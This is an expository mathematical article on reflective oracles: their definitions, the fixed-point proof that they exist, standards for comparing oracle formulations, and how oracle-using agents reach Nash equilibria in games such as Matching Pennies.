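# Reflective Oracles in Game Theory and the Equivalence of Their Formulations

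## Players who predict each other, and what it means for two oracles to be equally powerful

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a computer program and a number p, and answers whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than p. The program can itself consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed the idea from 2013 on. They wanted a model of rational agents who can reason about a world that contains other agents as capable as themselves.

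Reflective oracles now have several definitions. Some versions answer questions about a single bit of output and others about a whole stream of bits. Some give useful answers only about programs that are sure to halt. Researchers have sometimes called one version no more powerful than another, which can mean at least four different things.

### Matching Pennies between two programs

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) turn both players into deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and give each the other's source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that for any procedure that takes source code as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own source code. The same technique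 produces two programs that each contain the other's code, so self-reference alone does not make this setup impossible.

If both players take the obvious approach of running the opponent's code and responding to its output, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses.

The two programs cannot both predict each other perfectly, even if they have some way to do it without running each other. The programs are deterministic, so each plays either heads or tails. Suppose the first plays heads. The second predicts this and plays tails; the first predicts that in turn and plays tails, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the first plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. In a 1987 passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, the game theorist Ken Binmore made the related point that a universal Turing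 machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

A natural next step is to give each player a halting oracle, a device that always correctly reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop. A player can then predict any opponent that is an ordinary program by checking whether the program stops and running it if it does. But the opponent in this game also has a halting oracle, so it is not an ordinary program, and the oracle's guarantee does not cover it. A stronger oracle could handle machines with halting oracles, but the same problem would recur once both players had the stronger oracle. No deterministic oracle can be right about every machine that uses it, because one can write a machine that uses the oracle to predict its own action and then does the opposite.

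Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same regress for prediction. For any deterministic oracle A, there is a best predictor for the hypotheses that can be approximated from below using A, but A is not enough to compute its forecasts. The halting oracle for machines that use A is enough, but using it also enlarges the set of hypotheses, and it cannot compute the best predictor for the larger set. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, has the corresponding defect. It can reason about any computable environment but is not computable itself, so its hypotheses do not include an environment with a second AIXI in it.

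### Randomness as the way out

Classical game theory escapes the regress by letting players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, if the second player shows heads with probability q, the first wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. Unless q is 1/2, the first player does best by always playing the more likely side, and the second would then gain by always showing the other. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to toss fair coins.

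The meaning of the probabilities is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes two main readings, that players really use a randomising device to choose or that the probabilities describe other people's uncertainty about the choice. Fallenstein and colleagues object instead that a game in the classical theory begins with a complete list of its players, as though players were a special kind of object, while in the real world they are as much a part of the surroundings as rocks and clouds.

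Their own construction starts from a single agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the consequences they cause. For a program inside a simulated world, this means working out what would happen if one replaced the program's output with 0 or with 1 while the rest of the world worked the same way. Opponents are part of the rest of the world, so they need no separate treatment.

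The agent and its world are both probabilistic oracle machines. These are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) that can also flip coins and query an oracle whose answers may be random. An agent with two actions uses a single query to ask the reflective oracle, in effect, which action has the higher expected value, and then acts on the answer. The agent always halts because it never runs its opponent.

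The machine that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts no longer causes a contradiction. Suppose it queries the oracle on whether it will itself return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case in which the oracle may randomise. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) adds that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin. Similarly, when two agents play Matching Pennies, each ends up indifferent between heads and tails because the other plays each with equal probability.

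Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that Nash equilibria exist, shows that such an oracle exists. The theorem is about a rule that assigns a set of points to each point of a space. If the space is compact and convex (roughly, it has no missing edges and no dents), if every assigned set is non-empty, compact and convex, and if the rule respects limits, then some point lies in its own assigned set. For games, the points are combinations of mixed strategies, and the rule assigns to each combination the set of best replies to it. For oracles, each point is a complete table of answer probabilities, and the rule assigns to each table the set of all tables that would be correct about machines using it. A table that lies in its own assigned set is therefore correct about the machines that use it.

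All of this assumes that every player consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call that assumption critical and find it hard to justify for humans. They are more comfortable with it for a single agent that models itself together with its surroundings, and they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

### How the definitions multiplied

The first published version, which Benya_Fallenstein (2014) introduced on 15 November 2014 in *Topological truth predicates*, used set theory rather than machines. It was a function that takes two mutually exclusive sentences of set theory and indicates which is true, or gives an arbitrary value if neither is. Paul Christiano commented that probabilistic machines would be easier to follow than logic, and recalled working out such a version with Jessica Taylor in April 2013. According to jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, a machine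 version came next, which answered 0 about any program not certain to halt. The multi-bit oracle of Benya_Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, followed on 25 January 2015. Within two months, *single bit reflective oracles are enough* had returned to one bit. The game-theory paper followed in the same year, and MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced it together with a companion paper on AIXI and on Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction on which AIXI is based. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied the oracles to games that never end in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended that work in 2025. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presented its own universal predictor alongside reflective oracles.

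### Four meanings of equal power

The two forum posts of early 2015 already use different standards for equal power. The multi-bit post grants that multi-bit oracles "aren't actually more powerful than single-bit oracles", based on a construction by a colleague, Marcello, that uses three separate tricks to build a multi-bit oracle from a single-bit one. The single-bit post instead rewrites each hypothesis as a program that reads all the bits so far and returns only the next one, so nobody needs to ask a multi-bit question. Marcello's result is that a single-bit oracle can be used to answer multi-bit questions, while the rewriting does the same work without those questions, and either could hold if the other failed.

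Marcello's claim uses simulation as its standard. One oracle simulates another if a program with access to the first can correctly answer every query that the second accepts. A definition usually admits many oracles, so to compare two definitions we must show that every oracle of one kind yields some oracle of the other. The simulated oracle must also answer correctly about programs that call the simulated oracle itself, since its queries are about those programs.

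One can also ignore the queries and compare what the oracles make computable. For an oracle O, take the class of all probability distributions over bit sequences whose next-bit probabilities some machine with access to O can approximate to any chosen precision. This class depends heavily on O. The definition that Wyeth and colleagues use lets an oracle assign any probabilities to the missing output of a program that never halts, so every distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle makes them all computable, because there are only countably many programs. The pooled classes of all the oracles that fit a definition therefore contain every distribution, so they are useless for comparing definitions. The set of distributions common to all the classes is more informative. It includes every distribution that an ordinary computer can approximate to any chosen precision,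 and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether it includes anything else.

Kusum shows that a single predictor can encode the whole class of a fixed oracle. The construction starts with an optimal predictor, meaning that no hypothesis in the class does better than it by more than a constant factor. It then changes the predictor's forecast at every history that consists of zero or more 1s followed by a 0. Each new forecast is 1/3 + p/3, where p is one next-bit probability of one machine in the class. Anyone who can look up the forecast can recover p by multiplying by three and subtracting one. No sequence of bits passes through more than one of these histories, so the changes reduce the probability the predictor assigns to any sequence by at most a factor of three.

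Good prediction alone does not guarantee that two predictors are equally powerful. Given any predictor that assigns positive probability to every finite string, Kusum constructs a second whose probabilities for those strings are within a factor of two of the first's, but which encodes an infinite sequence of bits that no algorithm can compute from the first. It is not known whether this can happen with two optimal predictors in the reflective class.

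Two standards for comparing oracles, by the distributions they make computable and by whether one can simulate the other, agree for any two particular single-bit oracles A and B. Suppose that everything computable with A is also computable with B. Then B can approximate the probabilities stored in A's special predictor. One of these belongs to a machine that puts a given query to A and returns the answer, so it is exactly the probability that A answers 1. A program with access to B can compute that number to any precision it needs, toss a coin with that bias, and so simulate A. Conversely, if B can simulate A, then B can run every machine that uses A. The two standards can differ only when one compares whole definitions or different kinds of query.

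Game theorists will care more about whether two oracles support the same theorems about equilibrium and decision. This can require much less than simulation. In a game between n agents with two actions each, Fallenstein and colleagues need the oracle to be right about only n queries, one per player, and it may be wrong about everything else. Two oracles can also support the same theorem but lead to different play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a coordination game in which Ann picks up or down, Bob picks left or right, and both get 1 for up-left or down-right and nothing otherwise. With one reflective oracle they play up-left, and with another they play down-right. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the theorem that the agents play a Nash equilibrium holds in each case. Answering a reader's question in 2014, Fallenstein said that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced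 to the oracle". By this standard, a change of definition matters only if it breaks a theorem. Making the oracle's answers to different players correlated might do so, because the players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently.

Finally, the oracles can be compared by how hard they are to compute. Kakutani's theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one, and for a while it was unclear whether any reflective oracle had a place in the usual ranking of uncomputable objects. The 2016 paper constructs one that is limit-computable. This means an ordinary program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer probabilities, though nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is. Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, since some make arbitrarily complicated distributions computable. A fair comparison of two definitions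 should therefore use the easiest oracle to compute that each allows.

If B is limit-computable and simulates A, then A is limit-computable as well. But two oracles being equally difficult to compute implies little about the other standards. The halting oracle, for example, is also limit-computable, because a procedure can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it stops. A machine with a halting oracle can simulate any limit-computable reflective oracle, because it can check whether a converging sequence of guesses will ever again move by more than a given amount. Two players with halting oracles could therefore agree to behave like agents with a reflective oracle and toss fair coins at Matching Pennies. They would still have no general way to predict an opponent who used the halting oracle differently.

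## The single-bit reflective oracle and the proof that it exists

Later papers build on or depart from the definition that Fallenstein and colleagues gave in 2015. The definition uses probabilistic oracle machines that can flip coins with any rational bias. A machine queries the oracle O with a pair (M, p), where M is a machine of the same kind and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle returns a single bit, written O(M, p). The machines take no input, so any data M needs must be part of its program.

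Suppose that M, when it runs with O, is certain to halt and return 0 or 1. The oracle must then meet two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

Neither condition applies at a tie, when the probability is exactly p. One can read the answer 1 as "at least p" and the answer 0 as "at most p", so at a tie both answers are true.

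Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even for the same pair. A program that sends a tied pair twice may receive a 1 and then a 0. Because the calls are independent, a table of the probability that the oracle answers 1 for each pair (M, p) describes the oracle completely.

The definition counts (M, p) as a query only if M halts and returns 0 or 1 with probability 1, and whether it does can depend on the oracle. Let C be a program that flips a fair coin and returns the result. Let W be a program that keeps sending (C, 1/2) to the oracle until it receives a 1, and then returns 1. Because C returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 to (C, 1/2) with any probability. If it answers 1 a tenth of the time, W halts with probability 1. If it always answers 0, W runs forever. The pair (W, 1/2) is therefore a query with respect to the first oracle but not the second, and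 the two conditions don't restrict what the second oracle answers about W. An earlier version, as Benya_Fallenstein describes it, required M to halt with probability 1 no matter how the oracle behaves, which rules out W.

An oracle is *reflective on R*, where R is a set of queries, if it meets both conditions for every query in R. It is *reflective* if it meets them for all queries.

### The liar machine and the echo machine

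In this notation, the machine L that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts returns 1 − O(L, 1/2). Under the two conditions, the oracle must answer the query (L, 1/2) with a fair coin flip. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is less than 1/2, then L returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and the first condition requires x to be 1. If x is greater than 1/2, then L returns 1 with probability less than 1/2, and the second condition requires x to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2.

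The same reasoning works at other thresholds. If a machine returns the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself at threshold p, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1 − p. For example, at threshold 1/3 the oracle answers 1 with probability 2/3, so the machine returns 1 with probability 1/3. The definition lets the oracle answer 1 with any probability at a tie, but the machine's program can make only one probability consistent.

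For other programs, the oracle can be correct with more than one probability of answering 1. Let E be an echo machine, which returns O(E, 1/2) unchanged. If the oracle always gives the same answer, whether 0 or 1, E always returns that answer, which makes it correct. Answering 1 exactly half the time also works, because it produces a tie. Any other probability fails. For example, if the oracle answers 1 three quarters of the time, E returns 1 with probability 3/4, which is above 1/2, so the oracle should have answered 1 every time.

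### The existence theorem

One machine at a time, such puzzles are easy to solve. A reflective oracle has to solve all of them at once, including those in which many machines query the oracle about one another. Theorem 2.1 of the 2015 paper states that this is possible, in two parts:

(i) There is a reflective oracle.

(ii) For any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and answers 1 with the same probability as O on every query outside R.

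In part (ii), O can be any oracle. O′ copies O's answers outside R, even when they are wrong, but inside R it must answer correctly about what the machines actually do. For example, suppose O always answers 0, T is a program that returns 1, and D is a program that returns the oracle's answer about (T, 1/2). Let R contain only (D, 1/2). The correct answer about (T, 1/2) would be 1, but O′ copies O's answer of 0. D therefore returns 0, so O′ must answer 0 about (D, 1/2).

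Part (i) follows from part (ii) if R is the set of all pairs. The proof never uses the assumption that the machines in R halt, so R can include pairs that are not queries. The resulting oracle is correct about every machine that halts when it uses that oracle. Taking R to be only the set of queries would look slightly circular, because which pairs count as queries depends on the oracle, which does not exist yet.

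### Two tables

A tiny change in the oracle's answer probabilities can make a machine's behaviour jump. For example, the machine W returns 1 with probability 1 whenever the oracle has a positive probability of answering 1 about C, but returns nothing when that probability is 0. Fixed-point theorems do not apply to maps with such jumps, so the proof cannot simply correct a table of answer probabilities by working out how often each machine returns 1 when it uses that table.

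Fallenstein and colleagues deal with this by using two tables. The first, query(M, p), is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p). The second, eval(M), is a number between 0 and 1 that stands in for the probability that M returns 1. Initially, eval can be wrong, so the proof constrains it with rules that each involve only one step of the computation. The proof treats the contents of a machine's tapes as part of the machine, so M after one step is another machine with its own entry in the eval table.

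A pair of tables (query′, eval′) is a *correction* of a pair (query, eval) if it satisfies the following rules. The rule for eval′(M) depends on M's first step.

| First step of M | Rule for eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| A deterministic step, leading to N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip, leading to N with probability r and to N′ with probability 1 − r | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
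| Halting with output 0 | 0 |
| Halting with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |
| A call to the oracle on (K, p), leading to N if the answer is 0 and to N′ if it is 1 | (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |

The rules for query′(M, p) are the two conditions of the definition, with eval(M) in place of the true probability. If (M, p) is in R, then query′(M, p) is 1 when eval(M) > p, 0 when eval(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 when eval(M) = p. If (M, p) is outside R, then query′(M, p) is the probability that the original oracle O answers 1.

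We are looking for a fixed point, a pair of tables that is a correction of itself. At a fixed point, the entry for W satisfies eval(W) = q + (1 − q) · eval(W), where q is query(C, 1/2). If q is positive, the only solution is eval(W) = 1, which is the true probability. If q is 0, the equation reduces to eval(W) = eval(W) and allows any value. The sudden jump is gone because eval(W) is 1 for every positive q, and 1 is still allowed when q is 0.

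Suppose we have a fixed point, and let O′ be the oracle that answers 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). We need to show that eval is correct for machines that use O′. We prove by induction on the number of steps T that eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M returns 0 within T steps.

For T = 0, this only requires eval(M) to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose it holds for T. If M halts at its first step, the bounds for T + 1 follow from the rules for halting. Otherwise M moves to one of its possible next states, and its chance of returning 1 within T + 1 steps is the weighted average of those states' chances of doing so within T steps. The rules make eval(M) the average of those states' entries with the same weights, so the lower bound holds for T + 1. The upper bound follows in the same way.

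The step for oracle calls relies on the oracle's answers being independent. Whenever a machine sends (K, p), the oracle returns 1 with probability query(K, p), regardless of its earlier answers in the run. If the oracle instead repeated its earlier answers, a machine's future could depend on calls that its current state no longer records, and one entry per state would not be enough to describe that future.

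As T grows, the two bounds become

P(M returns 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M returns 0).

If M almost surely returns 0 or 1, the two ends are equal and eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1. The rules for query then become the two conditions of the definition, so O′ is reflective on R. If M might run forever, the ends can differ and eval(M) can lie anywhere between them. Later definitions rely on this freedom.

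### Why a fixed point exists

Repeatedly correcting the tables does not generally lead to a fixed point. For the liar machine, once the entries for its halting states are in place, only q = query(L, 1/2) and e = eval(L) matter. A correction replaces e with 1 − q, and replaces q with 1 if e is above 1/2 and with 0 if e is below 1/2. Starting from (q, e) = (0, 0), the pair becomes (0, 1), then (1, 1), then (1, 0), and then (0, 0) again, so it never reaches the fixed point at (1/2, 1/2). That fixed point exists only because the rule lets q take any value from 0 to 1 when e = 1/2. If the oracle had to answer 0 at every tie, there would be no fixed point.

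The proof uses Kakutani's theorem because exact answers need a theorem about rules that assign sets. If the answer probability instead rose continuously from 0 to 1 in a narrow band around p, every pair of tables would have essentially one correction, and a simpler theorem about continuous functions would be enough. But the oracle would be unreliable inside the band, so an agent that used it to compare two actions could choose the slightly worse one.

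Its conditions are easy to check here. The space consists of all pairs of tables with entries between 0 and 1. It is convex because averaging two pairs entry by entry gives another such pair. It is also compact if convergence of tables means convergence of each entry, by Tychonoff's theorem that any product of compact sets is compact.

For a fixed pair of tables, each new entry in a correction either has to equal a particular number between 0 and 1 or can be anything in that range. The rules depend only on the old tables, so the choice of one new entry never restricts another. The set of all corrections is therefore a box in infinitely many dimensions, with some sides of length 1 and the rest of length 0. Such a box is non-empty, closed and convex.

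The last condition is that the correspondence has a closed graph. Suppose a sequence of pairs (query_n, eval_n) converges to (query, eval). Suppose also that each pair has a correction (query′_n, eval′_n), and that these corrections converge to (query′, eval′). We have to show that (query′, eval′) is a correction of (query, eval).

- Each rule for eval′ that fixes a value is an equation between a few entries, made from sums and products. Both sides converge, so the equation still holds in the limit.
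- Outside R, the entries of query′ are constant, so nothing changes in the limit.
- Inside R, suppose that eval(M) > p. Since eval_n(M) converges to eval(M), it is also above p for all large enough n. From then on query′_n(M, p) is 1, and so its limit is 1, as the rule requires. The case eval(M) < p works the same way.
- If eval(M) = p, the rule allows any value, so there is nothing to check.

The freedom at ties matters in the last case. If eval_n(M) is p + 1/n, every query′_n(M, p) is 1 and so is the limit, even though eval(M) equals p. Requiring the answer 0 at ties would exclude that limit, and the graph would not be closed.

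Kakutani proved his theorem for finite-dimensional spaces, but these tables have infinitely many entries. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended it to compact convex sets in any locally convex Hausdorff space, which includes the space of these tables. Ky Fan published a similar extension the same year, and the 2015 paper cites Fan's.

Glicksberg's proof starts with a margin of error and finitely many points, chosen so that every point of the set is within the margin of one of them. Kakutani's original theorem, applied to the finite-dimensional region these points span, gives a point within the margin of its own assigned set. As the margin shrinks, these approximate fixed points cluster around some point, which is an exact fixed point because the graph is closed. For oracles, an approximate fixed point is a table that nearly matches one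 of its own corrections on a finite list of entries.

### Sequences and metrizability

The closed-graph check used sequences, which are not enough in some infinite-dimensional spaces. Cole Wyeth raised this point in a comment on Benya_Fallenstein's multi-bit post, which contains a proof of the same form. Fan's theorem requires upper semicontinuity, another way of saying that a set-valued rule respects limits. According to Wyeth, the closed-graph property can replace it only if the space is metrizable, meaning that its notion of convergence comes from some measure of distance.

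The space of tables is metrizable because there are only countably many programs and rational thresholds. One can therefore number the entries 1, 2, 3, ... and define the distance between two pairs of tables as the sum over i of 2^(−i) times the difference between their i-th entries. In his comment, Wyeth reaches the same conclusion using a theorem from Walter Rudin's textbook *Functional Analysis*, and he and his colleagues later included the argument in their own existence proof. The post had already stated, without explaining why, that countability makes it sufficient to consider sequences.

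The requirement seems narrower than the comment implies, because Glicksberg's version applies to closed graphs in any locally convex Hausdorff space, metrizable or not. It can do so because it defines closedness with nets, which generalise sequences. Metrizability matters only for checking closedness with sequences instead, which could fail if tables had uncountably many entries. For example, the set of tables with at most countably many non-zero entries would then contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its members without being closed. The existence proof could still be repaired, since the argument for each rule works just as well with nets.

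### Many oracles meet the definition

There are uncountably many reflective oracles. Let C be the fair coin, and let R contain every pair except (C, 1/2). For any x between 0 and 1, part (ii) of the theorem gives an oracle that answers 1 to (C, 1/2) with probability x and is correct about everything in R. It is also correct about (C, 1/2), because that query is a tie and any answer is allowed, so the oracle is reflective.

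The same trick can store any infinite sequence of bits instead of one number. Adding useless instructions to C gives infinitely many different programs C₁, C₂, C₃, …, each of which still returns a fair coin flip. We can then fix the oracle's answer to (Cₖ, 1/2) as the k-th bit of the sequence. Part (ii) again guarantees that a reflective oracle with these answers exists, and a program can read the sequence one query at a time. The sequence could, for example, record which ordinary programs halt.

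Wyeth and colleagues describe a more general way of building reflective oracles with chosen answers. They start with a set of machines that query the oracle only about one another, and find answers that are correct for those machines. They then use part (ii) to extend these answers to all other queries, which they compare to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis. The original answers remain correct because the machines in the set never query the rest of the table. Each of the three consistent answers about the echo machine E therefore belongs to some reflective oracle.

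A mixture of two reflective oracles is not always reflective. If one oracle always answers 1 to (E, 1/2) and another always answers 0, combining their tables with weights 3/4 and 1/4 gives an oracle that answers 1 with probability 3/4, which is not one of the three consistent values. This does not conflict with the existence proof, which requires each set of corrections to be convex but does not require the set of fixed points to be convex.

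The forum post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* shows that gaps can appear even when the oracle may answer a query with any probability. Player A flips a fair coin. Player B queries (A, 1/2) and plays move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query, then plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. With an oracle that answers 1 half the time, B plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 25%, 25% and 50%. With an oracle that always answers 1, B always plays move 1. Halfway between these behaviours, the probabilities would be 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. For B to play move 1 that often, the oracle must answer 1 with probability √0.625, or about 0.79, but B then plays moves 2 and 3 about 16.6% and 20.9% of the time. No oracle produces the halfway behaviour. This makes it harder to choose the players' strategies first and then find an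 oracle to match.

Many oracles meet the definition, so a statement such as "a reflective oracle can solve the halting problem" is ambiguous. An oracle that stores the right bits in its answers about C₁, C₂ and so on can solve it, but if another oracle stores zeros there, the program that reads those bits gets only zeros. A claim about the power of reflective oracles therefore has to hold for all of them.

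Every reflective oracle lets a program find the probability that a machine M returns 1, to any precision and without running M, as long as M almost surely returns 0 or 1. The program queries (M, 1/2) and keeps the upper half of the interval from 0 to 1 if the answer is 1, or the lower half if it is 0. It then repeats this with the midpoint of the half it kept. After k queries, the interval has length 2^(−k). Wyeth and colleagues note that the search may behave randomly if a midpoint exactly equals the probability, but that it still converges to the right value. For example, if M flips a fair coin, the first answer might be 1. All later thresholds are then above 1/2, so every later answer is 0, and the interval shrinks toward 1/2 from above.

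The search is guaranteed to find the true probability, but for a machine that uses the oracle, that probability can depend on which oracle it uses. For the echo machine, the search correctly converges to 0 with one reflective oracle, to 1/2 with another and to 1 with a third.

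## From oracle answers to Nash equilibria and back

An agent could use this kind of search to choose between two actions by estimating the expected utility of each more and more precisely until one estimate was clearly higher. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this doesn't deal with ties. If the actions are exactly equally good, the estimates never separate and the agent never acts. It could stop at a fixed precision, but then it might pick the slightly worse action. Ties are common in games such as Matching Pennies.

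Fallenstein and colleagues' agent instead asks the oracle to compare the two actions directly. If the actions tie, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is fine.

### One agent and one query

A program F models the agent's environment. Given an action, 0 or 1, F simulates the agent taking that action and returns a description of the outcome. If the agent is unsure about the laws of physics or the starting conditions, F first draws a hypothesis according to the agent's probabilities, then simulates it. F can call the oracle and can contain other agents, but it must almost surely halt whichever action it receives. A lookup table gives each outcome a rational-valued utility between 0 and 1. This range loses no generality, because rescaling utilities does not change which action is best.

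The agent needs one more program, which Fallenstein and colleagues call E (it has nothing to do with the echo machine). E works as follows:

1. Run F(1) and look up the utility u₁ of the outcome.
2. Run F(0) and look up the utility u₀ of the outcome.
3. Return 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise return 0.

The difference u₁ − u₀ lies between −1 and 1, so the expression in step 3 is a valid probability. The agent A queries (E, 1/2) and plays the answer, so A = O(E, 1/2). It never runs E or F.

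Theorem 3.1 of the 2015 paper states that A is certain to choose an action with the highest expected utility if and only if O is reflective on the single query (E, 1/2). To prove it, let U₁ and U₀ be the expected utilities of the two actions. E returns 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 when U₁ > U₀, below 1/2 when U₁ < U₀, and 1/2 when they are equal. Reflectivity therefore requires the oracle to answer 1 with certainty if action 1 is better and 0 with certainty if action 0 is better, and allows it to give either answer with any probability if they are tied. Since A plays whatever the oracle answers, these are also the conditions for A to maximise expected utility.

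In an example from the paper, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If the utilities are 1 and 3/4, E returns 1 with probability 3/8, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent gets $20.

A single run of E gives little evidence about which action is better, but the oracle's answer depends on the probability that E returns 1. Suppose action 1 yields utility 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, while action 0 always yields 1/2. E then returns 1 with probability 0.505. Distinguishing E from a fair coin would take thousands of runs, but a reflective oracle answers 1 every time.

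Wyeth and colleagues extend the same comparison to expected utilities that a program can only approximate. Their machine in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while refining its estimate of (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2. It stops when the digits and the estimate are precise enough to determine whether the random number is above or below the true value. This almost surely happens after finitely many digits, so the machine returns 1 with probability exactly (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, even though it only ever approximates that value.

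### Several agents in one world

With n agents, F takes a list of n actions. Each agent i has its own utility table and machine Eᵢ, and plays Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2). To compute the outcome of one of agent i's actions, Eᵢ runs the other agents' programs to get their actions, and runs F on the full list. The code of E₁ therefore contains the code of A₂, which contains the code of E₂, which contains the code of A₁. Kleene's theorem allows this circular reference, and it doesn't cause an infinite loop because each agent program makes one oracle call and halts.

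These agents define an ordinary game. Player i's payoff for a list of actions is player i's expected utility when F runs on that list. Theorem 4.1 states that the probabilities sᵢ with which the agents play action 1 form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if O is reflective on the n queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

Mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player gives positive probability to an action that has a lower expected payoff than another of that player's actions (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*). Inside Eᵢ, the other agents make separate oracle calls, so their actions are independent, as they are under mixed strategies. The expected utilities that Eᵢ compares are therefore player i's expected payoffs against the others' mixed strategies. By Theorem 3.1, player i avoids the worse action exactly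 when O is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2). Applying this to every player proves the theorem.

If F returns the list of actions, the utility tables can contain any rational payoffs between 0 and 1. Because a reflective oracle exists, the theorem then implies that every such game has a Nash equilibrium.

In some games, the oracle's answers are forced. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3 and mutual defection gives each 1/3, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Action 1 is defection. Defecting is better by 1/3 whatever the other player does, so each player's E returns 1 with probability 2/3. The oracle must therefore answer 1, and both agents defect. This happens even if they run identical programs, because the causal calculation changes one agent's action while holding the other's fixed.

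### Matching Pennies with an oracle

Let the winner of Matching Pennies get 1 and the loser 0. The player who wants the choices to match plays action 1 with probability a, and the opponent plays it with probability b. Playing 1 gives the matching player an expected payoff of b, and playing 0 gives 1 − b. The matching player's machine therefore returns 1 with probability

(b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b.

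The opponent expects 1 − a from playing 1 and a from playing 0, so the opponent's machine returns 1 with probability

((1 − a) − a + 1)/2 = 1 − a.

Suppose a > 1/2. The opponent's machine then returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle answers 0 and b = 0. Then the matching player's machine never returns 1, so a = 0, a contradiction. If a < 1/2, the same steps give b = 1 and then a = 1, another contradiction. So a = 1/2. If b were not 1/2, the oracle would give the matching player a definite answer, so a would be 0 or 1. The only consistent answers are therefore a = b = 1/2.

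The oracle's threshold is always 1/2, but the equilibrium probabilities need not be. Suppose that matching on 0 now earns the matching player only 1/2, and nothing else changes. If the opponent plays 1 with probability b, the matching player is indifferent when b = (1 − b)/2, so b = 1/3. The matching player still tosses a fair coin, since the opponent's payoffs are the same as before. The oracle must now answer the opponent's query with 1 a third of the time. The opponent would do equally well with any other probability, but only this one makes the matching player indifferent.

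If both players win by matching, as in the coordination game of Ann and Bob, the first machine returns 1 with probability b and the second with probability a. Each machine echoes the other player, and the pair has three solutions, as the echo machine does: both players always play 0, both always play 1, or both toss fair coins.

Fallenstein and colleagues compare the oracle's consistency with a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard described for causal decision theory. An action *ratifies itself* if it is still the best one once the agent takes into account the evidence of having chosen it. A matching player who settles on heads against an opponent who predicts accurately has evidence that the opponent will play tails, and so would rather have played tails. A player who tosses a fair coin has no such reason to prefer a different choice.

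### Finding an oracle for a given equilibrium

Theorem 4.1 derives an equilibrium from an oracle. For the other direction, we start with an equilibrium (s₁, …, sₙ) and look for a reflective oracle that produces it. Let the oracle answer 1 to each query (Eᵢ, 1/2) with probability sᵢ. By Theorem 4.1, these answers are correct for the n queries. Part (ii) of the existence theorem then extends them to a complete reflective oracle, as long as F doesn't query the oracle. If F made other queries, the answers added by the extension could change the payoffs.

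The n queries must also be about different programs. Suppose two players each get 1 if their actions differ, and both run the same program with the same query. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, their shared machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x, as the liar machine does. So x must be 1/2, and the players succeed only half the time. The game has two better equilibria, in which one player always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, but an oracle can't answer one query with two probabilities. Adding an instruction that has no effect to one player's machine makes the queries different, and each of the better equilibria then comes from some reflective oracle.

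### More than two actions

An agent with k actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then compare the better of the two with action 2, and so on, making k − 1 oracle calls in a run. Each comparison uses a machine like E for that pair of actions. The agent always switches to a strictly better action and never to a strictly worse one, so the action it ends with has the highest expected utility.

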